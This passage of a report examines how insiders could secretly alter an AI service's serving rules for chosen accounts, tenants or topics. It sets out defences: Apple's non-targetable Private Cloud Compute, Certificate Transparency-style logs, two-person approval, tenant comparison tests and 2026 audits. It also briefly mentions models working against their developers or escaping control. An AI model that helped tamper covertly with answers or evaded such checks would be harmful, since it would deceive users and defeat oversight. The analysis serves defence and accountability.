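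These reservations apply less well to a targeted change in the serving layer. An insider who biased a ministry's choice of insurer would do real harm without causing a catastrophe, and would not need a model as capable as a human researcher. An audit of the model, however good, would miss the change if it applied only to the ministry's accounts.

The position paper is more hopeful. Its authors think a secret loyalty gives defenders something definite to look for, because it serves a specific person or organisation. A targeted change does too, because it has particular victims and usually a beneficiary. An investigator who suspects a beneficiary can ask which customers' decisions matter most to it, and start by checking the service those customers receive.

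The table shows how the scope of a change affects who could notice it and how an insider might explain it, assuming the change alters answers enough for an attentive person to notice.

| Scope | Who could notice | Can outsiders reproduce it? | Innocent explanation available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Any user, journalist or outside tester | Yes, from any account | A bug, a new version or a general policy |
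| Region | Users there, and people who compare answers across borders | Yes, if the service treats them as being in the region | Local law, language or a gradual release |
| Topic | Anyone who asks about the topic and knows enough to judge the answer | Yes, once they suspect the right topic | A safety or legal policy, or a side effect of training |
| Tenant | The customer's staff and technical team | Only with the customer's help | A setting that the customer requested, though the customer can deny this |
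| Named accounts | The people on the list, and employees who see the rule | Only with a listed person's help | An experiment, a test group or action against abuse, until someone checks who is on the list |

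## Checks that do not depend on users noticing

A company can design a service so that nobody, including its own staff, can treat one user differently without leaving evidence that other people can check. Apple calls a version of this property non-targetability. Such a design would remove the main advantage of a narrow change. Few AI services work this way, so most buyers must rely on controls inside the provider, their own tests and outside auditors.

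### Hiding the user from the service

When a request is too demanding for an iPhone or Mac, Apple can send it to Private Cloud Compute (PCC), a set of data-centre machines that run larger AI models. PCC is designed to stop anyone from reading a particular person's data, rather than to protect the answers from tampering. But an attacker who wants to do either to a chosen person must first pick out that person's requests. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* sets the goal that "targeting users should require a wide attack that's likely to be detected".

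An ordinary AI service looks up the user's account before it decides where to run her request. PCC keeps her identity away from the software that makes this decision, in four steps:

1. The device leaves anything that identifies the user out of the routing information. The load balancer learns little more than which model the request needs.
2. The device proves that it may use the service with a single-use credential based on a blind signature. Apple signs the credential without seeing its contents, so it can later recognise its own signature but can't tell which device the credential came from.
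3. The request passes through a relay that another company operates, which hides the device's network address. To steer requests by address, an attacker would have to compromise both the relay and Apple's load balancer.
4. The load balancer offers the device a small group of machines, and the device encrypts the request so that only those machines can read it. The load balancer doesn't know who is asking, so it can't choose a special group for one person.

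Suppose the service spreads requests evenly across 1,000 machines, and an attacker controls one of them. Any given request from his target has a one in 1,000 chance of reaching that machine. To raise the chance to one in two, he would need to control 500 machines, which would also receive half of everyone else's requests.

Other users might still notice nothing. Each machine decrypts the requests it handles, so tampered software could leave most answers unchanged and act only on requests whose text revealed the sender. Non-targetability forces the attacker to compromise many machines, but someone still needs a way to detect the compromise.

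### Publishing the software

Apple has people's devices check the machines. Each machine uses its security hardware to produce a signed statement of the software it is running, a process known as attestation. Apple lists every approved version in a public log, and devices refuse to send requests to a machine whose software isn't in the log. If an employee installed a private version on a few machines, devices would stop sending them requests.

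Apple also promises to publish the software itself, so that researchers can look for hidden rules. It offers them tools for running a copy on a Mac, and Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* announced rewards for people who find flaws in its security or privacy claims. The company removed the remote login tools that administrators normally use to repair servers, so an insider can't use them, even during an outage.

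The security firm Trail of Bits called non-targetability "a really interesting design idea" that nobody had applied to machine learning before, and noted that it reduces the harm from leaks in the hardware (*PCC*, 2024).

Users still have to trust Apple in several ways. The company writes the device software that performs the check, and it approves the software on the servers. It publishes the server software mainly as compiled code, which is harder to read than source code, and releases only part of the source. It may also take up to 90 days to publish a version after listing it in the log. The log would preserve evidence of a malicious version, but that evidence might not come to light until after a ministry had chosen its insurer.

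The hardware also has to be genuine. Apple photographs the components of each machine at high resolution before sealing it, and an observer from outside the company monitors the checks when machines arrive at the data centre. In a report covering the year to July 2025, Apple's management makes assertions about the controls over the system that prepares machines for PCC (Apple, 2025).

Apple has since begun running some requests on Google's cloud. According to its *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple keeps a permanent ledger of the Google hardware involved. For components that could leak user data, attestation relies on at least two independent vendors, so a single dishonest vendor could not vouch for a tampered machine. Apple said it would phase in the full protections during a summer preview.

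Even a perfect version of PCC would not stop Apple from changing the answers for everyone. It also would not reveal a bias that someone had trained into the model, because attestation only establishes which model is running. PCC's privacy protections also make investigation harder, because PCC deletes each request once it has returned the answer. A user who didn't keep a strange answer can't ask Apple to look it up.

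### Certificate Transparency and split views

A public log helps only if everyone sees the same log. People who protect websites have worked on this problem for years. When a browser connects to a bank, it checks a certificate, a signed statement that an encryption key belongs to the bank's web address. The organisations that issue certificates, called certificate authorities, sometimes give one to the wrong party, who can then impersonate the bank. If the impostor shows the false certificate to only a few customers, the bank may never see it.

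Certificate Transparency addresses this by putting certificates in public logs, as described in the RFC Editor's experimental specification *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*. The log operator signs a promise to add each certificate within a fixed time, and browsers can reject certificates without this promise. The bank, or a monitoring service working for it, checks every new entry for certificates the bank did not request. The logs don't detect false certificates themselves, so a bank that never checks the logs gets little protection.

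The operator makes later tampering visible by computing a hash of the log, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. It computes a fingerprint for each entry, combines the fingerprints in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one remains. It then signs this final fingerprint together with the number of entries. A log of about a million entries takes 20 rounds of pairing, so the operator can prove that a certificate is in the log by supplying 20 fingerprints. It can also prove that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order. This makes the log append-only, meaning the operator can add entries but can't secretly change or delete old ones.

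A dishonest operator could create a split view by keeping two logs, showing a few victims one that includes the false certificate and everyone else, including the bank, one that doesn't. Each log would pass any test run on it alone, just as a targeted AI service can look normal from any single account.

The two groups can expose the deception by exchanging their signed summaries, a practice engineers call gossip. If two summaries cover the same number of entries but have different fingerprints, the operator has signed two incompatible histories. Anyone who holds both can prove the misconduct without seeing the victim's screen or using her login.

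Comparing summaries works much better than comparing chatbot answers because honest summaries contain no random variation. One mismatch is enough to reveal a split view, and software can look for it without anyone becoming suspicious. Suppose a split view affects 500 of 100 million users, and 1% of users have software that compares summaries with an outside observer. There is a 99.3% chance that at least one of the 500 has the software. At the illustrative noticing rate used for people, the same 500 users would produce one useful report every five and a half years.

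But somebody has to build and run the exchange, and the victims' software must be able to reach an observer whom the log operator doesn't control. The specification describes gossip as an active area of research but doesn't define how to do it. The comparison can also harm privacy, because a browser that queries a log about a certificate reveals which site its user is visiting. The specification's preferred method is therefore for websites to supply the proof themselves.

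### What would carry over to an AI service

A provider could record each version of its serving rules in an append-only log and attach to every answer a reference to the version used. The rules would include filters, decoding settings, routing conditions and any account lists they use. The table compares this log with Certificate Transparency.

| Certificate Transparency | Equivalent for an AI service | Main difficulty |
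|---|---|---|
| The log holds certificates | The log holds versions of the serving rules | Rules change often and may be confidential |
| A bank looks for certificates it did not request | A tenant looks for settings it did not request | Individual users rarely request settings, so they have less to check against |
| Browsers reject unlogged certificates | The user's software rejects answers produced under unlogged rules | The provider must prove which rules it actually ran |
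| Observers compare signed summaries | Tenants and auditors do the same | Somebody has to run the exchange |

The log should contain the complete rules rather than a record of what each person received. Two people can legitimately get different answers under the same rules because they live in different countries or work for different tenants. If both see the same fingerprint for the complete rules, they know that the provider has committed to one set of conditions, including those that treat them differently, but they don't know whether each condition is justified.

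Most providers couldn't publish the conditions in full. A list of tenant settings would reveal who the customers are and what they have asked for. Certificate logs have a milder version of this problem, because they can reveal website names that the owners would rather keep private. Publishing the exact conditions for safety routing could also help people avoid the safeguards.

A provider could instead publish only the fingerprints, show each tenant the rules that apply to it, and let an auditor read the rest. A fingerprint would stop the provider from quietly replacing a rule later, but outsiders would depend on the auditor to judge the rule itself. The log would also have to cover the whole system, which xAI's published Grok prompts did not.

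Copying PCC's anonymous requests would be harder. The service could still personalise its answers if the user's device put the relevant details into each request, since it would not need to know whose details they were. But a provider that can't link requests to accounts can't easily notice that one customer has spent a month asking about weapons. OpenAI relied on such links when it rerouted suspicious Codex accounts. A provider would have to decide whether protection against its own insiders is worth losing some protection against dangerous customers. It could reasonably decide differently for a bank's staff, whom the bank has already identified, than for anonymous members of the public.

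### Controls inside the company

A provider that keeps using accounts can still make it hard for an employee to add a rule alone. The simplest control is to require a second person to approve every change to the serving rules. The software has to enforce this, because people can ignore a written policy. Grok's prompt was changed without proper approval twice in 2025, even though xAI had a review process.

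Reviewers also miss things. If each reviewer has an 80% chance of recognising an illegitimate rule, there is a 96% chance that at least one of two reviewers who judge independently will recognise it. The second reviewer adds much less if she works for the person who wrote the rule, or assumes that the first reviewer has read it carefully. An executive can put pressure on both, so the approver for the most sensitive rules should report to somebody outside the executive's control, such as a board committee.

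Rules that name accounts or tenants deserve the closest review, because their author has to justify the choice of names. Before approving such a rule, the reviewer can ask for the customer request or abuse record that prompted it, and can require an expiry date. Someone outside the engineering team can confirm the request with the customer.

An append-only change record preserves rules even after someone deletes them. Suppose an internal auditor picks 10% of the rules in force on the first day of each month. She has a 72% chance of examining a rule that lasts for a year, but only about a 2% chance of examining one that lasts for a week, because it will probably be gone before she looks. If she samples from the record of all changes instead, she is as likely to find the short-lived rule as any other change made that month. She can avoid relying on chance by reviewing every recorded rule that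 names an account.

Each entry in such a record can include the fingerprint of the previous entry, so that hiding a change to one entry would require rewriting all the later ones. An administrator who can rewrite the whole record could still do this, so somebody else, such as the auditor or a few large tenants, must regularly receive the latest fingerprint. Automatic checks must also compare the rules running on the servers with the approved ones, because even a perfect record of approved changes won't include a change that bypassed approval.

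#### Emergency fixes

Engineers may object that approval takes too long when something goes wrong. An hour spent looking for a second reviewer could do real harm in cases like xAI's bot posting praise of Hitler, or OpenAI editing ChatGPT's prompt late on a Sunday night to reduce flattery.

A provider could allow one engineer to make an urgent change that expires after a day unless somebody else approves it. The system would record the change immediately and alert people outside the team. Certificate Transparency makes a similar compromise by letting a browser accept a certificate before it appears in the log. According to its specification, a false certificate could be in use for up to twice the permitted logging delay before anyone can find it in the log, or two days if the limit is 24 hours.

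The emergency route could also allow fewer kinds of change than the normal one. Most urgent repairs restore an old version or turn a feature off for everybody, so the company could require normal approval, even in an emergency, for any change that singles out specific accounts. It would need an exception for accounts that are attacking the service, and reviewers should examine each use of that exception the next day.

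Apple's PCC is stricter and gives administrators no emergency access. This protects users from insiders, but it leaves engineers with less information for diagnosing faults. Anthropic took weeks to trace its faults in 2025, even though its engineers had much more access than Apple's do.

### What a tenant can check

A tenant can compare the answers it gets with those an outsider gets by asking a law firm or consultant to open a second account as a normal customer, in the firm's or consultant's name. The two accounts should have the same settings but different billing details and network addresses. The tenant should send the same fixed prompts from both accounts at once, in a random order.

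Staff can simplify the comparison by deciding beforehand what to look for. Suppose a ministry asks 200 questions about insurance from both its own account and an outside account, and records whether each answer favours a certain insurer. The two accounts' results match on 170 questions. On the other 30, only the ministry's answer favours the insurer in 22 cases, and only the outside answer does in eight. If the accounts received the same service, each of the 30 differences would be equally likely to fall in either direction, and a split at least this lopsided towards the ministry's account would happen about once in 120 tests.

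That would justify a second test with new questions, but not an accusation. The provider might be running a legitimate experiment on one of the accounts, and a ministry that ran this test weekly would get such a result by chance about once every two and a half years.

Comparing the accounts will not reveal a change that affects both, so the tenant should also compare new answers with its old ones, by eye or with a statistical test.

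A contract can give the tenant information that tests can't, by requiring the provider to record with each answer which model responded, which version of the serving rules applied, and whether a filter or experiment affected the result. OpenAI already shows developers the responding model in their request logs. The contract could also require the provider to regularly send the tenant a list of every rule that mentions it. The tenant knows what it has requested, so it can spot an unfamiliar setting more easily than an outside auditor.

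An insider could falsify this information, just as they could falsify a model label, but independent approval and a shared change record would make that harder. The tenant's own tests don't rely on the provider to report honestly.

### What the auditors of 2026 will examine

AI companies made several promises of outside scrutiny in autumn 2026, but these mostly concern dangerous behaviour by models. On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. The accord's four layers are technical controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor and an independent committee of the board.

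The external auditor is supposed to assess whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection systems work, which could include controls over who can change serving rules. But according to Kumari's *US AI accord*, the document emphasises cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems. It doesn't specify a single testing method or a common auditor, so each company could satisfy it without having anyone check the rules for particular tenants.

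#### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic has gone furthest in giving outsiders access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported in October that six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. The METR employees can publish their findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, but METR can publicly question them.

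Customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture remain off limits to METR. It is unclear whether a rule that names a tenant would count as customer data. If it did, METR could not see the rules that matter most here. Anthropic could solve this by replacing customers' names with codes. An evaluator could then see that a rule applies to one tenant and ask why, but she would still need someone with access to the names to check the answer.

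OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations on 16 November. The organisations' access includes source code, monitoring systems and conversations with engineers, which could help them understand the serving layer. But OpenAI said the first assessments would focus on models during training and internal use. Apollo Research, one of the four, will investigate whether models might work against their developers, which is a different problem from an employee editing a routing rule.

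*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can say when OpenAI has refused. These limits matter for targeted changes because it was employees who exposed Greyball.

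The independence of evaluators is also a concern. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting company Accenture for its evaluation work, although the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess. The companies worry that published findings could reveal trade secrets. An evaluator checking serving rules could often avoid this dispute, because she can report that a rule lacked approval without describing how the model works.

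#### Illinois's audit law

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes a law, signed by the governor on 6 July 2026, that requires annual outside audits starting in 2028. It applies to companies that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. It does not cover companies that only resell or host someone else's model. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

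The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* doesn't mention serving rules. The auditor checks whether the company follows the law's requirements on catastrophic risk, which means a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve one of a few dangers, such as help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. A serving rule that nudged one ministry towards an insurer would fall far outside this definition.

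The law requires companies to describe how they protect model weights from unauthorised modification by insiders, but only for unreleased models, so the requirement doesn't cover the serving layer of a released model. The whistleblower protections cover employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who maintains billing or routing software might not qualify.

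An auditor could still come across a problem, because she must assess the company's internal controls in detail and may see any material reasonably necessary for the audit. If production changes did not need a second person's approval, she might think the company badly governed in general. But the company can require her to read documents on its premises without taking notes, and it can redact the published report to protect trade secrets or security. A tenant reading that report might not learn whether she had looked at serving rules.

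Companies might also be reluctant to have auditors examine more than the law requires. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a law firm's guide for developers, warns that audit reports could become evidence in investigations and lawsuits. A large tenant could ask for a contract that fills this gap by requiring an annual check, by an auditor both sides accept, of every serving rule that applied to it during the year.
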